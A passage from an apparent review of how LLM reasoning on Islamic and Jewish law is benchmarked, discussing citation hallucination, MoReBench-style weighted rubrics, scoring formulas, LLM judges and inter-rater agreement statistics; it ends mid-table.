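GPT-5 averaged 76% on the simple tasks, 54% on the middle tier and 65% on the hardest. Elmahjub and colleagues argue that listing conditions requires exact knowledge of a text, whereas a model can discuss causes and maxims in general terms. They think its fluent generalisations hide a lack of textual knowledge.

Elmahjub and colleagues took their main example from al-Quduri's Hanafi manual. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly explained why the school forbids selling one debt for another. But when it listed Abu Hanifa's conditions for a *salam* contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods delivered later, it included two that were not in the reference answer: that the goods be available and that the parties specify the place of delivery. The researchers classed both as hallucinations.

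This example is weaker than it looks, because the model's supposed inventions are recognised Hanafi rules and the reference answer seems to be incomplete. Al-Marghinani's *Hidaya*, which builds on al-Quduri's manual, lists seven conditions from Abu Hanifa where the reference answer has six. The seventh is naming the place of delivery if the goods are costly to transport. The *Hidaya* also requires the goods to be available from the time of the contract until delivery. Claude still deserved to lose marks, because it did not mention that the parties must know the amount of the price.

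The high scores on complex tasks could also have simpler explanations. A question about an operative cause may need only one or two ideas, while an answer that lists five of six conditions can't get full marks. Some questions also contain much of the answer. One sample item asks the model to explain why a sale of "one of two garments" is invalid and to connect the reason to *munaza'a* (dispute), but the likelihood of a dispute is the reason. A sample analogy item names the rule against selling what one does not own, then asks the model to apply it to a car that the seller plans to buy next week.

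The analogy test has too few items to rank the models. Without worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 10 of the 12 items right and GPT-5 got 9. With examples, they got 7 and 6, which put GPT-5 level with Llama 3.1 8B. The 63 items on operative causes are more informative. GPT-5 scored 83% without examples and 78% with them, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 29% and 35%.

The explanation is still partly right, since even the best models were poor at recalling conditions and at naming whom an author cites. But Elmahjub and colleagues scored only the final answers, because they had no reference reasoning to compare the derivations with. We therefore can't tell from their results whether a correct cause came from knowledge of the text or from a good guess. Giving the models the books would be one way to find out. If missing texts are the problem, scores for listing conditions should rise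 much more than scores for explaining causes. Elmahjub and colleagues left such a test for later work. Their closed-book test is also stricter than al-Ghazali's standard, which allowed a jurist to look texts up.

The results are a good reason for a rubric to score sources separately from the analogy. DeepSeek R1 nearly matched GPT-5 on operative causes but did far worse on contract conditions and attribution. A grader who looked only at the causes would have rated the two about equally.

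### Checking citations automatically

Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Write Faithfully?*, built a pilot system that looks up citations. They took 50 titles from blogs by Islamic scholars and had GPT-4o, Fanar and the chatbot Ansari AI write an essay on each. OpenAI's o3 then searched for the cited verses, hadiths and other texts with a Quran lookup tool and web search. It labelled each reference as confirmed, partially confirmed, unverified or refuted, and deducted points for any that were not fully confirmed.

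On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o scored 3.38 for citations, Ansari AI 3.32 and Fanar 1.82. For Islamic accuracy, the scores were 3.93, 3.68 and 2.76. The top ranking is uncertain because a second automatic judge, which compared the essays side by side, chose Ansari AI as the most accurate on 42 of the 50 topics.

The four labels are more useful than a single hallucination flag, but readers can't tell from an average of 3.38 how many references were false. The prompts asked for reasoning and examples but not sources, so the score partly reflects how often each system cited sources without being asked. Only one person reviewed the judges' output. Web search may also seem to confirm a misattributed saying because many websites repeat it. The system mainly checked whether sources exist and whether the essays quoted them correctly. For a question answered within a particular school, it would also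 need to check how much weight that school gives each source.

Results for newer models are mixed. On Abdelaal and colleagues' multiple-choice fiqh questions, GPT-5 scored 83.5%, somewhat below Gemini 3 Flash, and no model scored above 76.7% on the questions that compare schools. These questions test knowledge of rulings and don't ask for sources. Akbar and colleagues collected answers from six AI systems to everyday questions about Islam and based their conclusions on 25 of them. They repeatedly found incomplete hadith references and missing attributions, and occasionally found hallucinations.

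Ziani trained Google's Gemma 4 12B to detect false answers about Islam. It labelled 93.5% of the test answers correctly and picked the verified answer from six options 89.5% of the time. These figures may be too high, because 600 of the training items came from the same dataset as the 600 test items. The model sometimes rejected an answer and then chose an option that repeated the same mistake. For instance, Fanar said that Anas ibn Malik was the last of Muhammad's companions to die. Gemma correctly marked this as false, then chose Anas ibn Malik itself. A model used to grade citations may therefore detect a wrong citation without being able to identify the right one.

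### Should an invented source void the answer?

A rubric can deduct a few points for an invented hadith, as it would for any other mistake, or fail the whole answer. *Ansari* supports the stricter penalty, arguing that a model that invents a hadith "manufactures religious authority". El Ganadi, in *The Illusion of Knowledge*, similarly argues that mistranslated hadiths can corrupt the evidence that scholars reason from. Small deductions also encourage invention. If an answer gains five points for supporting its operative cause with a text and loses two for inventing that text, it still gains three points overall.

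Failing an answer for any faulty citation would be too harsh, though. Ziani objects that a single hallucination label puts a wholly fabricated answer in the same category as a correct answer with one wrong date. Human scholars make small mistakes too. Akbar and colleagues attribute a score of 93.8% to Gemini 3 Flash in one place and to Gemini 2.0 Flash in another, but that is no reason to discard their study. Similarly, if an answer cites a real hadith by the wrong number, a reader can still find it.

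A fair penalty would depend on how much of the derivation relies on the invented source. To check this, the rater can reread the answer without the citation. If the operative cause or the permission then has no support, the answer should fail, however good the rest is. If the model added an invented remark by a minor jurist to an argument that stands without it, a deduction is enough. Invented words of God or Muhammad should fail the answer in either case, because readers may repeat them as scripture after they have forgotten the argument.

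The rule should apply only to sources that a rater has shown to be false. Mushtaq and colleagues also deducted points for unverified references, which could penalise a model for citing a rare but genuine manual. A specialist should check such a reference before any points are deducted. An answer without sources should still lose the marks for supporting its claims, so that a model can't avoid the risk of a deduction by citing nothing.

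Raters should keep the marks for the other criteria, whatever effect the failure has on the total. Researchers can then tell whether a model reasons well but relies on invented texts, or can't reason at all. Only the first kind of model is likely to improve much when it has a reliable library to search.

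## Turning criteria into a score that ignores the verdict

To compare models, researchers need to combine the marks for causes, weighing and sources into one score. They can give each criterion a weight and add up the weighted marks. It is hard to choose criteria and weights that let a good argument for permitting something earn the same total as a good argument for forbidding it. Nobody appears to have published such a rubric for Islamic or Jewish law. The closest example, MoReBench, covers secular moral dilemmas.

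### How MoReBench builds its rubrics

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 moral dilemmas for *MoReBench* and recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a rubric for each. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act on its own. In one dilemma, Alex, the strongest climber on a research expedition in the Himalayas, shows early signs of altitude sickness just before the final ascent, and the weather is getting worse. Going on would put Alex at risk, but turning back would mean losing data that could help treat hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body.

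The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in all, with 20 to 49 in each. The experts gave each criterion a nonzero weight from −3 to +3. A weight of +3 means a response is fundamentally flawed without the item, and +1 means the item is nice to have. Negative weights are for mistakes, with −3 for an error that makes the response harmful or ruins its reasoning. Fewer than one in ten criteria have a negative weight. A second expert reviewed every rubric.

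The criteria fall into five dimensions. The largest share, 39%, covers whether the response identifies the relevant considerations. Another 24% cover the "logical process", or how the response weighs those considerations against each other. The rest cover clear reasoning (13%), helpful outcomes (16%) and harmless outcomes (8%).

Chiu and colleagues told the writers not to rely on any moral theory. They wanted criteria that most good responses would meet, whatever their line of argument. They told reviewers to remove criteria that assumed claims many moral philosophers dispute.

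The expedition rubric follows these instructions fairly well. It gives 3 points for stating clearly whether to go on or turn back, and 3 more for explaining how the reasoning supports that conclusion. Four criteria, worth 9 points in total, credit reasons for going on, such as the possible treatment for hypoxia. Another four, worth 10 points, credit reasons for turning back, such as the danger that others may fall ill too. Someone writing a rubric on cultivated meat could check for a similar balance by sorting the criteria into those that help a permissive answer, a prohibitive one or neither, then comparing the total weights of the first two groups.

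MoReBench's instructions still let a rubric specify the right verdict in some cases, mainly when an AI system has to act or when all reasonable arguments lead to the same conclusion. For example, the expedition rubric takes off 3 points for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with a colleague. A religious-law rubric needs similar criteria for verdicts that contradict a decisive source, but those criteria are fair only if experts from every camp accept them.

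### The formula and a worked example

MoReBench's score is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight, ignoring minus signs. An answer satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding the mistake. If *p* is a criterion's weight and *r* records whether the answer satisfied it, the score is:

Σ (*r* × |*p*|) ÷ Σ |*p*|

The printed formula is slightly different. Its numerator multiplies *r* by the weight and by the weight's sign, which makes every weight positive, and *r* is +1 if the response *fulfilled* the criterion and −1 if it did not. Read literally, this formula raises the score when a response makes the mistake that a negative criterion describes. That contradicts the accompanying text, in which such mistakes lower the score and the worst possible response gets 0. Elsewhere Chiu and colleagues count a negative criterion as satisfied when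 the response does not fulfil it, which corrects the sign.

The published results also suggest that *r* was either 1 or 0. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning satisfied 27% to 34% of the criteria in four of the five dimensions, and its overall score was 36.1 out of 100. If *r* had been +1 or −1, a model that failed most criteria would have had a negative score.

A small rubric for Amina's swap of bitcoin for ether shows how much the coding matters. The permissive answer follows the Hanafi account based on weight but does not address the objection about silver and iron. The prohibitive answer follows Ibn Taymiyya's account based on monetary function and addresses an objection to it, but includes an invented quotation attributed to a minor jurist.

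| Criterion | Weight | Permissive answer | Prohibitive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names an operative cause and whose account of it the answer follows | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Argues that bitcoin and ether have, or lack, that cause | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to a known objection to that cause | +2 | No | Yes |
| Separates the school's own rulings from their extension to cryptocurrency | +2 | Yes | Yes |
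| States what change in the facts would change the verdict | +1 | Yes | No |
| Invents a source | −3 | No | Yes |

The weights add up to 14, ignoring the minus sign. Suppose an answer gains a criterion's weight in points when it satisfies the criterion and loses that many when it does not. The permissive answer satisfies criteria worth 12 points and misses one worth 2, so it scores 10/14. The prohibitive answer satisfies criteria worth 10 points but loses 1 point for the criterion it misses and 3 for the invented source, so it scores 6/14. If the two answers had made each other's mistakes, their scores would have been swapped, because no criterion depends on which verdict is right.

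| How the score is counted | Permissive answer | Prohibitive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plus if satisfied, minus if not | 10/14 (0.71) | 6/14 (0.43) |
| One if satisfied, zero if not | 12/14 (0.86) | 10/14 (0.71) |
| MoReBench's printed formula, read literally | 4/14 (0.29) | 12/14 (0.86) |
| HealthBench's formula | 9/11 (0.82) | 7/11 (0.64) |

The first two methods always rank answers in the same order, since the first score is twice the second score, minus one. Researchers only need to state which method they used. The literal reading reverses the ranking and gives the answer with the invented quotation the highest score by a clear margin.

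HealthBench, a test of medical answers, adds up the weights of the criteria an answer meets and divides by the sum of the positive weights. Mistakes have negative weights, so an answer with many of them can score below zero. HealthBench sets negative scores to zero. Chiu and colleagues criticise this because it can hide the difference between a useless answer and a harmful one.

As a side effect, MoReBench's formula gives points for mistakes a response doesn't make. Negative criteria carry about a tenth of the total weight in MoReBench, so a blank response would score roughly 10 out of 100. In the bitcoin rubric, it would get 3/14, or 21%, under the one-or-zero method. Each penalty a rubric author adds for invented sources raises the blank response's score.

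A weighted sum also can't ensure that an answer fails outright for inventing certain sources. If the prohibitive answer had cited an invented hadith, it would still score 10/14 under the one-or-zero method. In an average MoReBench rubric, which has about 23 criteria, a single −3 lowers the score by only about 6 points out of 100. The rubric therefore needs a separate pass-or-fail condition for such sources, and researchers should report its result next to the score.

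### Length, and which text to grade

Long responses have more chances to meet criteria. To offset this, Chiu and colleagues publish a second score, MoReBench-Hard, which multiplies a model's average score by 1,000 and divides it by the average length of its responses in characters. This correction changes the ranking. A small Qwen3 model had the highest ordinary score, 70.3, but its responses averaged 3,691 characters, so its corrected score was 19.0. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 50.9 with responses averaging 1,272 characters, which gave it the highest corrected score, 40.0.

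This correction is too crude for legal reasoning. A model that answered every dilemma with one evasive 100-character sentence and met no positive criterion would score about 10 before the correction and about 100 after it. A thousand characters is also very little space to state a cause, give evidence for it and respond to an objection. Setting the same word limit for every model and scoring the answers without a correction would be better.

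Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the models' thinking traces, the text that a model produces before its final response. When a model's maker did not release this text, they usually graded a summary of it. The traces averaged 55.0 and the final responses 72.3. A mufti or rabbi who reviews a draft ruling needs the reasons in the draft itself, so a religious-law rubric should score the final response.

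The traces are still useful for checking whether a model's reasoning affects its choice. Chiu and colleagues replaced some traces with an expert's argument for the opposite action. DeepSeek R1 then changed its choice 92% of the time, and GPT-oss-120b did so 81% of the time. When the inserted argument agreed with their original choice, they changed it only 10% and 2% of the time, respectively. A faulty derivation can therefore lead a model to a different verdict, at least in dilemmas like these.

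### Do opposite conclusions earn the same score?

Chiu and colleagues also tested whether their rubrics favour one side. For 30 dilemmas, six experts wrote arguments of about 500 words for a randomly assigned conclusion, at three levels of quality. A second group of five wrote strong arguments for the opposite conclusions. The rubrics distinguished the levels of quality. The two sets of strong arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.56).

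Chiu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics do not favour one line of reasoning over another. Their result shows that experts can argue for opposite conclusions and get similar scores on average, but 30 cases are too few to rule out a modest difference. The rounded averages are consistent with a true gap of roughly 9 points out of 100 in favour of the second group, or 5 in favour of the first. To claim that the scores are equal, researchers would have to decide in advance what gap they could tolerate, then show that the data exclude anything larger.

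The random assignment creates a bigger problem. Suppose every rubric gave 20 extra points to the more cautious conclusion. Chance decided which group argued for caution in each dilemma, so each group would receive the bonus about half the time and their averages would be similar. The same would happen if some rubrics favoured caution and others favoured boldness. The test mostly compares two groups of writers and could miss a strong bias in the rubrics. Scores within each group appear to have a standard deviation of about 13 points, which makes huge gaps in most dilemmas unlikely, but gaps of 10 or even 20 points could easily go unnoticed.

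A better test would compare two strong answers of the same length for each question, one by a qualified jurist who favours permission and one by a qualified jurist who favours prohibition. Researchers would subtract the prohibitive answer's score from the permissive one's. An average difference far from zero would mean the rubrics lean one way overall. A large difference on one question could mean its rubric is biased or one jurist wrote a better answer, so researchers would need several pairs of answers per question to tell which.

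### A rubric that does score the ruling

Elbadry, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) used a very different scoring method in *SAHM*, an Arabic finance benchmark that includes 2,000 test questions based on fatwas from official websites in seven Arab countries. An LLM judge compares each answer with the original fatwa and gives it up to 10 points: four for stating the same central ruling with its key justification, two for keeping the conditions and exceptions, two for doctrinal accuracy, and one each for clear Arabic and a direct answer.

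An answer that makes an excellent argument for the opposite ruling could lose all of these points except the two for language and directness. It can't earn the four points for the central ruling, and it will probably omit the conditions attached to a ruling it argues against. It could also lose the accuracy points, because misstatements that would change the fatwa count as errors under the rubric.

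This approach is reasonable for most of SAHM's questions, since the schools agree on 74% of them. Elbadry and colleagues found a significant dispute between recognised schools in 14.4% of the questions. They report that the reference answers to these present the valid alternatives and that the rubric accepts any legitimate ruling. However, the printed rubric requires the same central ruling as the reference, with no exception for disputes. A judge that follows it will accept an alternative only if the reference includes it, and nobody can list every legitimate ruling on an unsettled question in advance.

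In SAHM, Elbadry and colleagues do not penalise an answer for reaching the correct ruling through different but valid evidence. MoReBench is meant to allow different rulings as well.

In SAHM's rubric, the judge reports certain serious errors, including fabricated citations, as yes-or-no flags separate from the points. This would suit unsettled questions too, where an author could use such a flag as the pass-or-fail condition for invented scripture.

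### How specific should a criterion be?

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that MoReBench underrates models because many of its criteria are too narrow. They applied MoReBench's own rule that a criterion should fit most good responses. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checked 11,450 criteria and proposed new wording for those that broke the rule, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The two models rewrote 5,043 criteria, or 44%. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

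The wording of the criteria therefore affected scores more than the choice of model did, since only 11.7 points separated the best and worst models before the rewrite. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were also among the models tested, but there is little sign of bias toward their own answers, since their gains of 19.6 and 17.3 points were close to the average.

Zhu and Lazar also paired human-written criteria with model-written ones that made the same or a closely related point about a dilemma. Responses met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the model-written ones. The human versions often contained extra demands. Some added a word such as "honestly", and others required a response both to mention a consideration and to explain its effect. If a fiqh criterion combines "names the operative cause" with "gives evidence for it", an answer that does only the first gets no credit.

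The higher scores do not prove that the models reason well, because more general criteria are easier for both strong and weak answers to meet. Under the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro at 88.9. Applying these criteria to the weak and strong arguments that MoReBench's experts wrote would be a useful check. If the gap between their scores shrank, the rewrite would have removed real standards along with the unfair ones.

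Zhu and Lazar add that nobody can tell whether a score of 60 is good without human answers to compare it with. The experts' strong arguments offer a rough comparison, although Zhu and Lazar don't use them that way. These arguments, written by trained philosophers in about 500 words each, scored only 53 to 55 out of 100. A religious-law benchmark should report how qualified jurists score on it, or readers may mistake a normal human score for a failure.

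In religious-law rubrics, specific criteria, such as the one about the porter who does not get the traveller's concession, are easier to mark but may suit only one line of argument. A rubric's author can avoid this by making them conditional. For the bitcoin swap, one criterion could be, "If the answer bases the rule on weight, it explains why people may pay silver now for iron later." Another could cover answers that base the rule on monetary function. Each would be worth 2 points and only the relevant one would count, so every answer would have the same maximum score.

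Language models could help draft the criteria. When Zhu and Lazar had models write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas, those from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the content of the human rubrics. But those from Mistral 7B, a small and old model, covered 86%, so this may be an easy test. Models also added many considerations missing from the human rubrics, although nearly half of these were about practical wisdom or how to frame the problem. A jurist could use such a draft to look for missing interests, but would still have to check every claim in it about a school's law.

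### Choosing an LLM judge

Chiu and colleagues chose their judge by comparing candidates' marks with those of experts. Two experts marked whether responses by three models to 100 dilemmas met each criterion. This produced 7,176 decisions, and for each one the researchers picked one of the two experts' marks at random as the reference. They scored the candidates by F1, a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses, averaged over the "met" and "not met" decisions.

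They also calculated F1 separately for each of the three models and for the two types of dilemma, and ranked the judges by their lowest result, so a judge that graded one model's responses unfairly would rank lower even if its overall accuracy was good. GPT-5 did best with 77.5, but it cost $156 to run. GPT-oss-120b scored 76.3 for less than $2, so they chose it. Human experts compared with each other scored 72.9 on the same measure, so both judges matched the reference marks at least as well as a second expert did.

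Researchers in religious law could also measure the judge's accuracy separately for permissive answers, prohibitive answers and each school. Otherwise, a judge could be accurate overall but regularly miss good reasons in answers that reach a different verdict from its own. As in MoReBench, the judge should decide on one criterion at a time, because its own verdict has more influence on an overall mark.

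In SAHM, a model's score can depend a lot on which model judges it. Elbadry and colleagues scored the answers with Gemini 2.5 Flash and again with GPT-4o. They report that the rankings stayed the same, which is broadly true of the best and worst models. But the fatwa score of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 4.74 with Gemini to 2.24 with GPT-4o, which moved it from seventh to twelfth of 14 models. Anyone who publishes a ranking should therefore use at least two judges and report where they differ.

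### One rubric for everyone, or one for each school?

A common rubric would apply the same criteria to every answer, such as naming the operative cause and responding to the main objection. It allows direct comparison between answers, and researchers write and test only one rubric per question. But it requires every answer to use an operative cause, so Ibn Hazm, who rejected analogy, would fail the bitcoin rubric's first three criteria.

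Marking these criteria as not applicable prevents the unfair penalty but makes the score unstable, because only 6 of the 14 points would be left and 3 of those would depend on not inventing a source. It would be better to replace these criteria with others of equal weight about finding and applying the relevant texts.

Chiu and colleagues tried separate rubrics in a companion test, MoReBench-Theory. It has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five moral theories, and models must reason according to the theory they are given. On average, the models' thinking traces scored 65.9 for Kantian ethics, which bases duties on principles everyone could follow, and 56.7 for a theory that bases morality on what self-interested people would agree to. Chiu and colleagues interpret such gaps as partiality towards certain theories. But each theory has its own scenarios and rubrics, so some of the difference may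 come from harder criteria.

A comparison between schools would have the same problem. A model might score 70 on Hanafi rubrics and 60 on Maliki ones because it knows Hanafi law better, or because the Maliki experts were stricter. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by using the same questions for both schools and having jurists from each write benchmark answers.

Another option is to limit the questions to particular books. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, introduce IslamicTurathBench, a test of 3,465 questions based on 35 works of Islamic scholarship. They note that legitimate differences between scholars make grading open-ended answers unstable unless the expected answer has clear limits. They tie the fiqh questions strictly to the works they selected, all by Shafi'i authors. Someone writing a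 rubric for an unsettled question can't limit the verdict this way, but can list the accounts of the cause that a school recognises.

Separate rubrics can also let the verdict affect the score. If most of the Hanafi experts who write a rubric expect the swap to be lawful, they may include only the steps that lead to that conclusion. In Jewish law, even a rubric for Orthodox answers would have to leave open how far cultivated meat counts as meat, because Rabbis Schachter and Weiss disagree about it. The test with opposite conclusions is therefore as necessary within a school as between schools.

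The most practical design is probably a common core with a short supplement for each school. The core would cover points that every school can accept, such as representing sources accurately, separating existing rulings from new applications and stating what would change the verdict. Each supplement would cover the school's permitted methods and how it weighs sources. All supplements would have the same maximum score. Researchers could compare all answers on the core and use the supplement mainly to compare answers within one school.

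## How closely experts agree when they grade reasoning

A rubric score is useful only if another qualified rater would give the same answer a similar score. Otherwise a model could move up or down a ranking just because a different mufti or rabbi marked its answers. Researchers in secular law have measured this kind of agreement among lawyers, doctoral researchers and law students. Their figures range from near-perfect to barely better than chance, partly because the studies used different statistics and very different sets of answers.

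### Raw and chance-corrected agreement

Suppose two jurists each read 100 answers about Amina's swap of bitcoin for ether and mark whether each answer names an operative cause. They give the same mark to 94 answers, so their raw agreement is 94%. How impressive this figure is depends on how many answers named an operative cause.

| | Mixed answers | Mostly good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both jurists mark it met | 47 | 94 |
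| Only jurist A marks it met | 3 | 3 |
| Only jurist B marks it met | 3 | 3 |
| Both mark it not met | 47 | 0 |
| Raw agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 94.18% |
| Kappa | 0.88 | −0.03 |

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement two raters reached with the agreement they would have reached by chance:

(raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the jurists would agree if each gave out the same number of each mark as they actually did, but at random. In the mixed set, each jurist marks half the answers as met, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%, and kappa is 0.44 ÷ 0.50 = 0.88. In the other set, each jurist marks 97 answers as met. Chance agreement rises to 0.97² + 0.03², or 94.18%, which is slightly higher than the jurists' actual agreement, so kappa falls to about −0.03.

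Statisticians call this the prevalence problem, and researchers often cite it to explain away a low kappa. Here the low kappa also reflects real disagreement, because each jurist found three answers without an operative cause and none of those answers were the same. Six disputed answers are too few to show that the jurists are bad at spotting this fault, but the marks don't show that they are good at it either. The remedy is to grade more answers that fail.

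Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to rating scales and to any number of raters. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With an alpha of 0.09, two raters' marks for the same answer differ 91% as much as marks drawn at random from the whole set. Weighted kappa also suits rating scales because it counts small disagreements less than large ones.

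Some researchers instead report Pearson's correlation (r), which measures how closely two raters' scores rise and fall together. It ignores differences in strictness. If one rater gives three answers 4, 6 and 8 and another gives them 6, 8 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the raters never give the same answer the same score.

### Whether a point appears in the answer

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) clearly shows the prevalence problem. In the study, GPT-5.4 assessed recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The Court asks in turn whether the state interfered with the applicant's expression, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. Three senior law students read 60 of the model's assessments and marked whether each of the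 four steps was present.

The students disagreed about only 11 of the 240 steps. Raw agreement was 97%, but a version of kappa for more than two raters was 0.14. Raina and colleagues describe the low kappa as a known artefact, since almost every step was present and the agreement expected by chance was very high.

That explains the low number, but it doesn't show whether the students could reliably spot a missing step. The published averages imply that they recorded a step as missing in just 13 of their 720 marks. Each of the 11 disagreements needs at least one of those 13, which leaves at most two, too few for all three students to have agreed that any step was missing.

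Lee, On and colleagues (2025) report much stronger agreement in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*. Their benchmark, LEGIT, uses a language model to turn Korean court judgments into trees of legal issues. In one case, a family sues an insurer that refuses to pay after a death. The tree has the claim for payment at the top, the question of whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident below it, and questions about the cause of death below that. Raters mark whether an answer mentions each issue and whether it reaches the court's conclusion on it.

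Two independent groups of licensed Korean lawyers marked answers to 44 problems in this way, with an alpha of 0.87. This appears to be for the total score, where 5 of the 10 points depend on whether the answer predicts the court's final order. Those points are easy to agree on and separate answers sharply. Suppose half the answers predict the order correctly and the lawyers always agree on which ones. Even if their marks for the individual issues were pure guesswork, with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, alpha for the total would still be about 0.80. The lawyers probably did much better than guesswork, but 0.87 overstates what is known about their agreement on the issues.

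Deciding whether an answer makes a point can take expertise. Lee and colleagues found that LLM judges were more lenient than the lawyers because they accepted legal concepts that were similar but not identical to those in the rubric. The same problem would arise with a fiqh rubric. If an answer says that usury rules apply to gold "because it is money", a lenient rater might credit it with naming the Shafi'i cause. A stricter rater would notice that the Shafi'is confine that cause to gold and silver, and that the answer has given Ibn Taymiyya's version.

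For comparison, the experts in MoReBench reached a kappa of 0.75 on whether an answer met a criterion.

### Whether the point is well argued

The students in the European Court study also rated how comprehensively the model dealt with each step, on a scale from 1 to 5. Their marks were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. Raina and colleagues again attribute this mismatch to marks clustering near the top of the scale, but the explanation is less convincing here. Marks can easily fall within one point of each other on a five-point scale, since a rater who gave every step a 4 would be within a point of every 3, 4 and 5. The marks also varied a fair amount, with standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.1, and little of that variation reflected differences between answers that the students agreed on.

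The students did agree about averages. Raina and colleagues tried three prompts: one with an expert's step-by-step instructions, one with instructions the model had drawn from the Court's official guide, and one with no guidance on method. All three students' average marks put the prompts in that order. Individual errors tend to cancel out over many marks, so raters like these could be good enough to rank models on a benchmark, but not to decide whether a particular draft ruling deserves a jurist's attention.

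Noisy human marks also make it hard to test LLM judges. The study's three judges agreed with each other (alpha 0.41) more than the students did, but their ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent but not valid. That may be true, but an average of three students who agree this little is unreliable. By the usual formula for averaging raters, even a perfect judge would correlate with it at only about 0.5.

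Two lawyers agreed far better on Greek bar exam questions. In *GREEKBARBENCH* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025), they graded five models' answers to 87 questions, giving each answer separate marks out of 10 for its understanding of the facts, its citations of statutes and its analysis. Alpha averaged 0.74 across the three. That average doesn't show whether the lawyers agreed less about analysis than about facts, which would be the most useful comparison for someone designing a reasoning rubric.

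Several features of this study made agreement more likely. The lawyers could see the correct answer and had helped to design the scoring system, so they probably shared an understanding of it that new raters would lack. The answers also varied in quality. One model did so badly on one of the three exams that Chlapanis and colleagues replaced it for the other two. Raters easily agree that a very bad answer is worse than a good one, and every such pair raises alpha.

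Dividing an answer into small units can also improve agreement. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 150 questions about commercial contracts. Two legal experts rated the answers for correctness and relevance on a five-point scale. Experts also judged the answers after a language model had split them into separate assertions, tagging each one as correct, incorrect or irrelevant and adding any important point that was missing.

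Agreement on correctness rose from 115 to 132 of the 150 answers (77% to 88%). It rose for eight of the twelve contracts and fell for one. Agreement on relevance, which also covers omissions, barely changed (53% to 54%). Enguehard and colleagues, who work for a legal AI company and Amazon Web Services, suggest that relevance is more subjective. Smaller units make it easier to check each claim against the contract, but they don't help a rater decide which claims an answer needs.

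These appear to be raw percentages, and they are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Enguehard and colleagues note that typically more than 90% of the answers in their data are fully correct. Two experts who each gave full marks to a random 90% of answers would agree at least 81% of the time by chance.

Dividing an answer more finely can also make grading less consistent. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) decided against breaking the reasoning in Italian tax judgments into chains of small inferences because they expected the results to be more ambiguous and harder to reproduce. A fiqh rubric that asked raters to mark every inference in an analogy could have the same problem, since jurists may not agree on where one inference ends and the next begins.

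### How good the whole answer is

In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) measured how closely experts agreed on the overall quality of answers to law exam questions from the University of Zurich. Three experts, each with a Swiss master's degree in law and a doctorate completed or in progress, received brief instructions and independently scored 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores correlated at 0.70 on average, but the weighted kappa was 0.49. Two experts' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 1.95 points.

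The difference between 0.70 and 0.49 suggests that the experts broadly agreed on which answers were better but differed in how strictly they marked or how much of the scale they used. Fan and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is generous because a gap of two points out of ten could easily separate a pass from a fail. Differences in strictness are easier to correct than disagreement about the law, because researchers can have every expert grade the same few answers and discuss their marks before grading the rest.

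Graders of German law exams also disagree with one another. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Hufeld (2024) in which 23 graders scored 15 beginners' exams on the German scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. Only 42% of grades were within a point of the exam's average.

The gap between the highest and lowest grades widens as more people grade, so 6.47 points is larger than the typical disagreement between two graders. If the grades for each exam roughly followed a bell curve, two graders would typically have differed by about 1.9 points, which is still enough for one to pass a borderline student and the other to fail them.

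Nagl and colleagues collected three independent reviews of each of 45 solutions to exam-style cases. Some solutions came from people, some from people working with AI and some from models alone. The highest and lowest scores for the same solution were on average 23.9 points out of 100 apart, or 5.2 points on the German scale. Nagl and colleagues regard this as similar to Hufeld's result, but that gap tends to grow with the number of grades, and they had only three reviews per solution while Hufeld had 23 grades per exam. With three scores, the average difference between two of them is always two-thirds of the gap between the highest and lowest, so their reviewers differed by about 3.5 points on the German scale, nearly twice the estimate for Hufeld's graders. The reviewers used a detailed ten-dimension rubric, so a rubric does not guarantee close marks. The cases were also harder than Hufeld's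 beginners' exams, which may explain part of the difference.

Even so, Nagl and colleagues report a reliability of 0.84 for the reviewers' average score. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the solutions. For a single reviewer, it would be about 0.64. Both figures are high because the solutions varied so much. Human graders gave Llama 4 an average of 20 out of 100 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 78, a gap too large for disagreements of 16 points to hide. In the European Court study, all the assessments came from one strong model, so even modest disagreements hid the differences between the assessments.

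### Does agreement fall as the judgement becomes broader?

Raters are likely to agree most on whether an answer includes a given point, less on whether it argues that point well, and least on the answer's overall quality. The main figures seem to fit this pattern.

| What the raters judged | Study | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
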